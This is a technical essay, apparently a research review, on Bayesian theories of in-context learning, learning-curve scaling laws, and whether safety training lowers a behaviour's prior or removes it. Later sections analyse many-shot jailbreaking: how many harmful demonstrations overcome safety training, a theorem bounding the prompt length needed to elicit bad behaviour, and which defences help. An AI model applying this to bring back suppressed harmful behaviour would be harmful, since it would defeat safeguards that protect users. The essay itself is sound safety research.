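A Bayesian can reply that ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a prior over *all* rules from the normal distribution instead of those in the list. This is correct, and when Raventós and colleagues drew rules from a Laplace distribution instead, the transformer again approached the best predictor for the whole distribution. But the reply means abandoning the claim, derived from the training objective, that the training data fix the prior, because the network's prior was wider than its data justified. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold,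 and in small networks extra size raised it. The effective prior therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the data, and a Bayesian account needs to explain how.

### A network as a mixture of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer such an account. They describe a trained network as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor $M$, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor $G$, whose prior covers the whole distribution behind them:

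$$\text{forecast} = s(\eta)\, M + \bigl(1 - s(\eta)\bigr)\, G, \qquad s(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The weight comes from the log-odds of the two predictors after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks:

$$\eta(N, D) = \underbrace{\gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D)}_{\text{evidence from training}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}_{\text{penalty for complexity}}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. The last term is the gap between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power $\beta$. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate a predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data and measuring the size of the file. The memorizing predictor has the larger file when it must store many tasks. They fit three parameters: the exponent $\beta$, a scale factor $\gamma$, and $\alpha$, which makes evidence build up more slowly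 than the number of steps.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.08$ and the penalty is 8. After 2,500 steps, $\eta = 4 - 8 = -4$ and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 2%. Its weight is 50% after 10,000 steps and above 99.9% after 40,000. If the penalty doubles, the weight reaches 50% at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. So a network should generalize early and memorize later, and the switch should come disproportionately late when there are many tasks. Other researchers had already seen networks lose in-context learning after long training, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed the predicted delay.

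They tested the formula on urns of colored balls, linear regression and a classification task, across 72 combinations of task and network settings with 11 training runs each. They fitted the parameters on some conditions and predicted the others. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.97 for the networks' regression outputs, an average agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. These are very good fits for three parameters, especially as the formula uses no information about the network's weights.

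Some results fit the theory less well. In three of the classification conditions, the file-size measure failed, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to fix it. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also stopped short of the full memorization the theory predicts. Lowering the rate during training helped, but in one case the improvement disappeared when the warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning and memorization in the weights competed but also helped each other develop, and that the network ended with a hybrid of both.

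Wurgaft and colleagues also reject the claim that, past the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance to ridge regression, which kept shrinking. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same, but they also found that the distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so in relative terms the network was moving toward memorization. They expect the network to stop behaving like ridge regression eventually, though perhaps after a very long time. No run has shown this at high diversity, and their formula allows the delay to become infinite as the two predictors' answers converge.

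This work replaces the original claim more than it defends it. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model reproduces the pretraining distribution, and the prompt selects among its concepts. In the new theory, only one of two components works this way, and a preference for simplicity can outweigh it. The prompt also has a smaller role than in full Bayesian inference, where demonstrations that fit no training task would shift weight toward the generalizing predictor. In the new formula, training sets the weight $s(\eta)$ and the prompt never changes it. This hardly matters for the prompts Wurgaft and colleagues fitted, which all came from training tasks.

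Transformers do seem to handle prompts from new tasks differently. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers on dice, regression and other sequences, and report that a single network can use both methods. On training tasks, the network's internal state was an average of learned task patterns, with weights close to the Bayesian posterior. On new tasks, it relied on a nearly separate set of internal directions, which appeared only when training was diverse enough.

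### Which disagreements are about the algorithm

Gradient descent, second-order methods and step-by-step ridge regression are competing accounts of how the network calculates its forecast, and all of them can arrive at the same Bayesian forecast. The network's behavior distinguishes them only when the calculation falls short of that forecast, as in the one-layer network with enlarged inputs. Otherwise researchers have to examine the network's internals, for example by removing attention heads. The task-diversity threshold is a finding about the forecasts themselves, so it would hold whatever algorithm the network used. It refutes any theory in which the prior is simply the list of training tasks.

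Neither result transfers easily to language models, because nobody can yet count the tasks in a text corpus. The new tasks that Raventós and colleagues used were also only modestly new, since they were linear rules from the same distribution as the training rules. A language model past a similar threshold might handle an unfamiliar classification rule in a prompt but still be unable to take on a character unlike any in its training text.

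Which algorithm the model uses matters for the theory of fine-tuning as reweighting. If the model learns from demonstrations by copying them, it could repeat a behavior from its prompt without inferring any persona, and changing the prior over personas might do little to stop it.

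## What the shape of the many-shot curve can show

Bayes' rule alone does not predict a particular curve for how a model's error falls as demonstrations accumulate, and rival accounts can produce most of the same curves as Bayesian ones. Researchers have plotted the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the next answer against the number of demonstrations $n$ and fitted formulas to the curves, because different mechanisms should reduce error at different rates. A model that infers a hidden task should improve at a rate that depends on which tasks its prior allows, while a model that copies from its prompt should improve at a rate characteristic of copying.

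### What each prior predicts

Some loss would remain even if the model knew the task. The excess loss is whatever comes on top of that. Take two candidate tasks, a target and an alternative, which give the demonstrated answer probabilities $P^+$ and $P^-$. Let $L$ be the initial log-odds *against* the target and $g = \log(P^+/P^-)$ the evidence from each demonstration. Once the target dominates, the alternative's weight is about $e^{L-gn}$, so

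$$\text{excess loss} \approx \Bigl(1 - \frac{P^-}{P^+}\Bigr)\, e^{\,L - g n}.$$

The excess falls exponentially. In the earlier worked example with a prior of 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.001 after 12 demonstrations and 0.00005 after 15. With a longer list of tasks, the excess falls in much the same way, because the competing task that fits the demonstrations best loses its weight last and sets the rate.

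Now suppose the tasks form a smooth family described by $d$ numbers, like the slope and intercept of a line. The model never finishes choosing, because there are always other tasks very close to the true one. After $n$ demonstrations its estimate $\hat\theta$ misses the true $\theta$ by a random error with covariance of about $F^{-1}/n$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for one demonstration. Small errors raise the loss quadratically, so on average

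$$\text{excess loss} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top F\, (\hat\theta-\theta)\bigr] \approx \frac{d}{2n}.$$

For a fair coin whose bias is unknown at first, $d = 1$ and the excess after 100 tosses is about 0.005. The coefficient can differ at the edge of the family. For example, the earlier coin that always lands heads has an excess of about $1/n$, twice the usual value, but the exponent is still 1.

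A slower power law needs a prior in which the number of unknowns has no fixed limit. One example is a task that is a long table, with a separate unknown answer for each type of question. If the type of rank $r$ appears with frequency proportional to $r^{-2}$, the excess loss falls as $n^{-1/2}$. This matches the curve for the copying head, because a Bayesian can do little better than copy when the entries are unrelated. Another example is a noisy curve with a Matérn prior, a kind of Gaussian process whose parameter $\nu$ sets how smooth the curve is. With one input variable, the excess loss falls as $n^{-2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$.

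| Prior over tasks | Excess loss | Fall from 20 to 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, evidence of log 3 each time | proportional to $3^{-n}$ | by a factor of 3.5 billion |
| Smooth family with $d$ parameters | $d/(2n)$ | by a factor of 2 |
| Fairly smooth curve, $\nu = 5/2$ | proportional to $n^{-5/6}$ | by a factor of 1.8 |
| Rough curve, $\nu = 1/2$ | proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ | by a factor of 1.4 |
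| Table of separate answers, frequencies as $r^{-2}$ | proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ | by a factor of 1.4 |

The same learner can produce an exponential curve or a power law, depending on its environment. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers the share of its environment that a learner has yet to master. With $K$ equally common situations, that share after $D$ examples is $e^{-D/K}$. Very unequal frequencies give a power law instead, as they did for the copying head. So the Bayesian view does not automatically predict a power law, and an exponential curve is not a sign of Bayesian inference.

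### Power laws on harmful and harmless tasks

The best-known curves come from many-shot jailbreaking. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured the NLL of answers that safety training had made unlikely. Averaged over many prompts, it followed

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\, n^{-\alpha} + K_{\text{floor}}.$$

Here $C$ sets the starting level, or intercept, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls. The last term is the level the curve approaches. If it is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot.

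On a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, the curves for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all became straight after enough demonstrations. The models date from 2023, and the longest prompts contained a few hundred demonstrations. The base model behind Claude 2.0 also produced power laws on six harmless tests, including trivia, common sense and logical reasoning. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the return of suppressed behavior and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms.

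That is plausible, but a shared power law is weak support for it, because quite different mechanisms can produce one. Anil and colleagues analyze a toy network in which an attention head averages the information from all the demonstrations. The variance of this average shrinks as $1/n$, and the network's expected output approaches its limit at the same rate. The exponent is therefore 1, the same as for a smooth Bayesian family, even though the network has no prior over tasks.

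The exact form of the law is also unsettled. Among models of the Claude 2.0 family, larger ones had larger exponents. For an older family with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues could fit two ordinary benchmarks with a single exponent for all sizes, so that size affected only the floor. That formula did not hold for the psychopathy questionnaire. For the questionnaire they preferred a bounded power law,

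$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,\Bigl(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\Bigr)^{-\alpha} + K_{\text{floor}},$$

which levels off at small $n$ as well as at large $n$. It has one more parameter, so some improvement in fit is to be expected.

It also matters what kind of answer the NLL describes. A yes-or-no answer is a single choice. For longer answers, Anil and colleagues added up the NLL of every token, and on open-ended tasks the totals ran to hundreds of nats. A posterior over personas can explain only a limited part of a fall in such a total. For any latent concept $c$,

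$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;\le\; -\log p(c \mid x) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, c),$$

because the forecast is an average that includes $c$. Uncertainty about the persona therefore adds at most $-\log p(c \mid x)$ to the loss. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, that is 13.8 nats. If the NLL of a long answer falls by more than this, the model must also be learning something else from the prompt, such as the usual length or wording of the answers. A Bayesian can treat these as further latent concepts, but then the curve no longer measures belief in one persona.

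### What averaging does to a curve

Researchers usually fit the average over many prompts, and an average can have a different shape from every curve in it. Suppose the excess loss on each prompt falls exponentially, as $e^{-rn}$, but the rate $r$ varies from prompt to prompt. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate parameter $n_c$, a common choice for positive quantities, the average is

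$$\int_0^\infty \frac{n_c^{\alpha}\, r^{\alpha-1} e^{-n_c r}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\; e^{-rn}\, dr = \Bigl(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\Bigr)^{-\alpha}.$$

This is exactly the bounded power law. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n_c = 5$, the mean rate is 0.2. After 45 demonstrations, a single curve with that rate would fall to 0.0001 of its starting level, but the average would still be at 0.1, because the few prompts with the slowest rates make up nearly all of what remains. So a model that chose between two tasks on every prompt could show a clean power law in the published average.

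Averaging also affects the shape of measured learning curves. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models as they learned from practice in 134 task environments over 12 hours. An S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale fitted each model's average with an $R^2$ of at least 0.997. Individual tasks followed the curve less closely, and the fit improved as more tasks went into the average. These models learned from practice rather than demonstrations, but the same effect of averaging applies to many-shot curves. Bigelow and colleagues likewise note that their Bayesian model fits averages of a language model's behavior better than the raw data.

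The power laws in many-shot prompts therefore do not refute the idea of a short list of hidden tasks. Curves for single prompts would be a better test, though noisier.

### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the curve and tested it against the power laws. The figures below come from the September 2025 version. Their law for the probability of the next answer is

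$$p(n) = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-},$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the target and the alternative. This is the posterior predictive from the worked example with one addition, the efficiency coefficient $K$, which is unrelated to the floor of the power law. It multiplies the number of demonstrations, so the posterior log-odds are

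$$\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \log\frac{P^+}{P^-}.$$

With $K = 0.5$, the model needs twice as many demonstrations to reach the same belief. Arora and colleagues include the coefficient because a demonstration may contain many tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others.

The derivation assumes that all the demonstrations are identical, because otherwise the formula for one prompt would not carry over to the average. The assumption also affects what $K$ means. In the worked example, a demonstration of the usual answer adds log 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds of the target. If the demonstrations really came from the target task, one in ten would show the opposite answer and subtract log 7. The average evidence per demonstration would then be 0.79, and a perfect Bayesian would appear to have an efficiency $K$ of roughly 0.72. A fitted $K$ below 1 therefore does not prove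 that a model uses its evidence badly.

Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic language with five hidden concepts. They measured error as a root-mean-square difference in probability, divided by the average probability. When they fitted whole curves, the laws were nearly tied, at 0.0279 for the Bayesian law, 0.0274 for the power law, 0.0272 for the bounded power law and 0.0268 for a logistic curve in $\log n$. They then fitted only the start of each curve and forecast the rest. These are the averages over five sizes of network:

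| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law gave the best forecasts from very little data, but its lead over the power law was gone by 10% of the data. The lead also depended on a modeling choice. Arora and colleagues set some of the likelihoods equal to limit the number of parameters. Constraining them differently raised the error at 5% of the data from 0.049 to 0.060, and leaving them all free raised it to 0.182. However, the lead reappeared in a second set of networks with a different training schedule, where the error was 0.047 for the Bayesian law and 0.073 for the power law.

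The near-tie is informative because GINC has a short list of hidden tasks, so the excess loss of a good Bayesian predictor should fall exponentially, and a power law should fit noticeably worse. The networks may be poor Bayesian predictors, but it is at least as likely that the measure can't distinguish the two laws. The laws disagree most when the excess loss is already tiny. On the scale that Arora and colleagues used, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by only 1%, although their NLLs differ by a factor of 100.

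The fitted parameters provide separate support for the Bayesian law. The priors were noisy but roughly equal, in line with the training data. The efficiency $K$ rose with the length of the demonstrations, as expected if longer ones carry more information. But the priors were further from equal when the demonstrations were short, so a fitted prior partly reflects the form of the prompt.

Arora and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered commonsense and logical questions, three personality questionnaires and a set of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. The logistic law's error was lower than the Bayesian law's by a statistically significant margin,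 but the differences between the Bayesian law and the two power laws were not significant.

The Bayesian law's small lead over the power law comes entirely from one of the 42 combinations of model and test, Gemma 7B on the requests it should refuse, where the Bayesian law's error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. All four laws fitted that test badly for most models. On the other five tests, the laws' average errors range from 0.067 to 0.071, and the Bayesian law has the highest.

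Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how these models behave, but they do not claim to have proved it. They do rule out the toy attention network of Anil and colleagues as the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit better. That seems too strong, since the toy analysis describes only what happens after many demonstrations and does not predict the start of the curve.

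### Discounted evidence

Bigelow and colleagues keep the Bayesian form but let later demonstrations count for less. If every demonstration added the same evidence, the total would grow in proportion to $n$. They replace this with

$$\text{log-odds of the target} = -L + \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, evidence grows as the square root of $n$, so the first 25 demonstrations contribute as much as the next 75.

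The discount is the factor $N^{1-\alpha}$ from Wurgaft and colleagues' theory of training. They derived it by assuming that training loss falls as a power law, adding up the reduction over $N$ updates, and finding how many updates an ideal learner would need for the same reduction. Bigelow and colleagues apply the same calculation to demonstrations, because earlier studies had reported power laws for in-context learning too. In their model, the discount is an assumption chosen to match the data and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

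The formula also departs from a power law when the target is already likely. The NLL is then about $e^{L-\gamma n^{1-\alpha}}$, which falls faster than any power law. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 2$ and $L = 6.9$, the NLL would fall by a factor of about a million between 48 and 192 demonstrations, whereas a power law with exponent 0.5 would only halve it. For the NLL to follow a power law all the way down to zero, the log-odds would have to grow as $\alpha \log n$, which is slower than the formula's $n^{1-\alpha}$.

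The discounted law fits well where Bigelow and colleagues tested it. For Llama 3.1 8B, on five persona questionnaires with up to 128 demonstrations, predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. But the held-out data came from other strengths of activation steering, not from longer prompts, so these figures don't measure how well the law extrapolates to them. The models also date from 2024, although the analysis is from March 2026.

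### Why later demonstrations may count for less

One explanation for the discount is still fully Bayesian. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) studies how a language learner might conclude that a form is forbidden from never hearing it. The form might instead be allowed but used at an unknown and possibly very low rate. In the simplest case, with a uniform prior on the average rate and one observation in each context, an allowed form has probability $1/(n+1)$ of being absent from all $n$ observations. The evidence that it is forbidden is then $\log(n+1)$, so the first 99 absences add 4.6 to the log-odds and the next 99 add only 0.7.

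If allowed forms always had a rate of at least 10%, 99 absences would contribute at least 10.4, and the evidence would keep growing in proportion to $n$. So the growth of evidence can slow just because one of the hypotheses is flexible. A default persona with an unknown tendency to give a certain answer is flexible in this way. A long run of such answers is weak evidence against the default persona, since it might have a strong tendency to give them.

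The other explanation is that models read long prompts imperfectly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. The experiments gave models a record of outcomes and then new observations, either written out one by one or summarized as a count. If order is irrelevant, the count contains all the information, so a Bayesian should respond equally to both versions, however flexible its hypotheses are. The models responded more strongly to the count. In Qwen3-32B, the slope measuring how strongly the new evidence moved the estimate was 0.45 to 0.51 for a count and 0.22 to 0.27 for written-out observations. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the slopes were 0.80 to 0.89 and 0.23 to 0.47. This suggests that the models lose information when reading, though the task was to estimate how often something happens, which may not work like adopting a persona.

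Imperfect reading need not produce the smooth discount that Bigelow and colleagues assume. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a model in which older evidence can count for less than, the same as, or more than recent evidence. If each demonstration loses a tenth of its weight each time another follows, the total evidence can never exceed ten times what one demonstration provides. With log 3 per demonstration, that limit is 11.0. Ten demonstrations would then overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000, but no number of them would overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, because that requires 13.8. Under every law discussed so far, by contrast, enough demonstrations overcome any nonzero prior.

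More demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on tables of data rose by only about 1.8% between 8 and 512 demonstrations, and it declined after 64. GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. A language model with extra pretraining for this kind of task gained more than 15%, so the tables evidently contained more that could be learned. None of the fitted laws allows for a decline. Arora and colleagues met a similar problem as inputs approached the maximum length many models accept (the context window), and they discarded the last 10% of each curve.

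### How to separate the laws

The laws differ most in how the number of demonstrations needed depends on the prior. Let $n^*$ be the number that brings the target to even odds. If evidence adds linearly, $n^* = L/g$, so doubling $L$ doubles $n^*$. Under the discounted law,

$$n^* = \Bigl(\frac{L}{\gamma}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

and with square-root growth, doubling $L$ quadruples $n^*$. If evidence grows as the logarithm of $n$, doubling $L$ squares $n^*$. The following table sets each law so that the initial log-odds $L$ take 10 demonstrations to overcome.

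| Initial log-odds against the behavior | Linear evidence | Square-root evidence | Logarithmic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $2L$ | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| $3L$ | 30 | 90 | 1,000 |

The power law for the NLL can be put in the same units. When an answer is very unlikely, its NLL is close to the log-odds against it, so $C$ is roughly $L$ for a yes-or-no answer if the floor is zero. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 for an exponent of 0.5. Anil and colleagues describe this number as growing exponentially with the intercept, but that is because the intercept on their plots is $\log C$. Adding 1 to $\log C$ multiplies the number by $e^{1/\alpha}$.

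A decisive experiment would change only the prior, and by a known amount. GINC is suitable because the researcher chooses how common each concept is. The researcher could train some networks with a concept in 1 in 100 documents and others with the same concept in 1 in 10,000, which doubles $L$ from 4.6 to 9.2. If $n^*$ doubles, evidence adds linearly, and if it quadruples, the square-root law is right. The rare concept must still be common enough for the networks to learn it, which the researcher can check by testing whether all the networks end up equally accurate on it after many demonstrations. Nobody can set a language model's prior in this way, though activation steering may be a substitute.

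*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far a model's log-odds have moved from their starting point after each new piece of evidence, which removes the effect of the prior. After 16 pieces of evidence, the odds of the correct conclusion had grown by a factor of 2.7 for a version of Qwen3 that answers without reasoning first, but only 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. The pieces varied in strength, so these figures don't support one growth law over another. The same measurement with equally informative demonstrations, reported separately for each prompt, would show directly whether evidence grows linearly.

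Numerical tasks allow a stricter test than persona questionnaires, because researchers can calculate the best possible curve only for the numerical tasks. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen-3 models examples of functions drawn from known Gaussian processes. As examples accumulated, the models' errors generally approached those of the exact Bayesian method. Their errors were also well below those of a rule that copies the answer from the nearest example, so the simplest kind of copying can't explain their performance. In this test, the height of the curve is more informative than its shape.

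## Whether safety training changes the prior or the knowledge

On the reweighting view, safety training makes a harmful behavior less probable at the start of a prompt, but the model can still infer the behavior from demonstrations and continue it. Training might instead make the model worse at the behavior, or make each demonstration weaker evidence for it. The table below applies each change to the earlier worked example, where the target task has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and gives the probability of the next demonstrated answer.

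| Effect of training | After 6 demonstrations | After 12 | After 18 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prior falls to 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each demonstration counts half as much | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Target task gives the answer probability 0.5, not 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Losing an ability changes the final level of the curve, but a lower prior is much harder to distinguish from weaker evidence. The distinction matters for safety because enough demonstrations will overcome any nonzero prior and bring the behavior back, unless each one carries no evidence.

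### What training did to the Claude 2.0 curves

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law for harmful answers while 2023 models from the Claude 2.0 family went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. They then trained a model against many-shot jailbreaking by teaching it to give harmless responses to prompts with up to ten demonstrations. On prompts with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept again rose and the exponent hardly moved. Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller model had the same result, even when half of the training prompts were many-shot. The floor of the curve did not shift much either.

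A higher intercept with the same exponent looks like a lower prior, and in one case it is exactly that. Suppose the evidence grows as $\alpha \log n$ and the initial log-odds against the behavior are $L$. The odds against it after $n$ demonstrations are then $e^{L} n^{-\alpha}$. Once the behavior is likely, its NLL is close to those odds:

$$\text{NLL}(n) \approx e^{L}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

Lowering the prior increases $L$, which raises the intercept and leaves the exponent alone.

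The match fails while the behavior is still unlikely. The NLL of a yes-or-no answer is then close to the log-odds against it, so lowering the prior adds the same amount at every $n$, whereas raising the intercept multiplies the whole curve. For example, a curve that falls from 8 to 1 between 1 and 64 demonstrations has an exponent of 0.5. If the intercept doubles, the curve falls from 16 to 2. If the prior drops by 8 units of log-odds, the curve falls from 16 to about 8.5, which would look like an exponent of 0.15.

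The training experiments don't fit either case well, because they mostly measured long answers with total NLLs above 100 nats. For a change in the prior to explain a 30-nat rise in such a total, the prior would have to fall by a factor of about 10 trillion. A change in how the model usually words its answers is a more likely cause. Reinforcement learning can also sharpen all of a model's probabilities, which raises the NLL of any text the model would not have written itself. Anil and colleagues ran experiments to rule this out as the main reason for the higher intercept. Still, the constant exponent is weaker evidence for a changed prior than it first appears.

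After enough supervised training, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely. The Bayesian account predicts this if the harmless persona already has nearly all the probability. The rival account based on gradient descent also predicts it, since a model that already gives the right answers has no error left to correct. Harmful demonstrations still worked on the same model, which is more informative because training had evidently not switched off in-context learning.

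### Fine-tuning networks with known hidden tasks

Arora and colleagues could separate the prior from the knowledge more directly with GINC, the artificial language with five equally common hidden tasks. They fine-tuned their small networks on text from one task, varying the amount from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data, and fitted the Bayesian law to the new curves.

The fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favored task after a certain amount of fine-tuning. With more data, the networks also gave lower probabilities to correct answers within the other four tasks, which a change in the prior cannot explain. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their prior shifted, but Arora and colleagues report that the within-task probabilities changed at about the same point in networks of every size. If so, larger networks may lose some knowledge before their prior has fully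 shifted.

DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, did more damage, lowering the within-task probabilities even for the favored task. This can happen because DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. All the fitted laws, Bayesian or not, also described the curves less well as DPO went on. In a second set of networks, the laws' errors reached tens of thousands. The error measure divides by the average probability, so DPO had presumably pushed some probabilities almost to zero.

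Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version had a lower fitted prior on harmful requests and on three questionnaires about undesirable traits, but with enough demonstrations its fitted posterior still rose to nearly 1. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior, perhaps because it uses so much less computing power than pretraining.

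That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Under the Bayesian law, the posterior of the task that best fits the demonstrations always approaches 1 with enough demonstrations, so the only empirical finding is that it did so within the length of the prompts. The Instruct version was also better at in-context learning on every test except the harmful requests, so training had changed more than the prior. The comparison also covers only one pair of small models from 2024.

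### Forgetting as a mistaken guess about the task

The same question comes up with harmless abilities that fine-tuning seems to erase. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) propose that a fine-tuned model often still has the ability but too readily infers that a prompt calls for one of the fine-tuning tasks. In a synthetic setting, they recovered some of the lost performance by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, so mistaken inference explains some of the forgetting but perhaps not all of it.

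*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data could erase behaviors taught by earlier fine-tuning, such as putting final answers in a box or expressing concern for animal welfare, while leaving the model's general capabilities intact. This is compatible with a lower prior on the erased behavior, but intact general capabilities don't show that the model could still produce it. Putting demonstrations of the behavior in the prompt would test whether it can.

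*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the argument that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities, which later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can restore by accident. The review contrasts this with 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers built safety into pretraining, so that the models never learned the dangerous knowledge. These models resisted malicious fine-tuning through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. If ordinary safety training completely removed knowledge, its effects should be about as hard to reverse.

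### A theorem about long prompts

If training only lowers a behavior's prior, a long enough prompt should be able to bring the behavior back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

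and rate every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behavior in question. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The bad part has some weight, so $\alpha > 0$.
- Whatever text comes first, the bad part's average rating is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- Text from the bad part keeps supplying evidence for it. On average, each further sentence adds more than $\beta$ to its log-odds.

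Then for any small $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average rating is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

This is the log-odds formula with a margin for error. The prompt has to overcome initial log-odds of about $\log(1/\alpha)$, and each sentence shifts the log-odds by $\beta$. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer therefore lengthens the required prompt by only $6.9/\beta$ sentences.

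The theorem does not require a language model to run any particular algorithm, although Anil and colleagues describe it as assuming that language models do Bayesian inference. Multiplying a model's successive predictions gives a probability for every possible text, and conditioning any such distribution on a prompt reweights the parts of the mixture by Bayes' rule. The demanding assumptions are about those parts. A persona that complied for a while and then started to refuse would violate the assumption that the bad part stays bad. The assumption about $\beta$ fails if a model discounts old evidence so steeply that the total stays bounded, as in the earlier example of fading demonstrations. Wolf and colleagues can relax that assumption to let the evidence per sentence shrink as a power law.

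They also estimated the quantities in the theorem for Llama 2 models. No one knows how to extract the bad part from a model, so they used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in. Their estimates of $\log(1/\alpha)$ ranged from 18 to 30, and those of $\beta$ from 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives lengths of about one to seven sentences.

One finding by Wolf and colleagues counts against a pure change in the prior. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times smaller for a base model than for the chat model, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This suggests that such training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish, so each sentence of it carries more evidence. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ rose from 6 to 30 while $\beta$ rose from 1 to 5, their ratio, which mostly determines the length, would not change. Wolf and colleagues leave this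 explanation as a conjecture, and it depends heavily on how well the stand-in represents the real bad part.

### Warnings and demonstrations of refusal

Wolf and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, a well-behaved passage at the start of a prompt gives only limited protection, because the amount of text needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the passage's length. This suggests that a short warning should have little effect against hundreds of demonstrations.

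Anil and colleagues found that prompts with 205 harmful demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding demonstrations of refusal cut this only to 54%, whereas a written warning against manipulation cut it to 2%. On the log-odds scale, the refusals lowered the success rate by 0.3 and the warning by 4.3.

The weak effect of refusals is odd if demonstrations are independent evidence, because a persona that complies with everything should almost never refuse. In the worked example, one opposite answer divides the odds by 7. If the posterior on every prompt had been 61%, a single refusal of that strength would have cut it to 18%. A Bayesian can reply that the 61% may be an average over two groups of prompts, one with a posterior near 1 and one near 0, so that a few refusals change the outcome on only a few prompts, but then the warning must have been extremely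 strong evidence.

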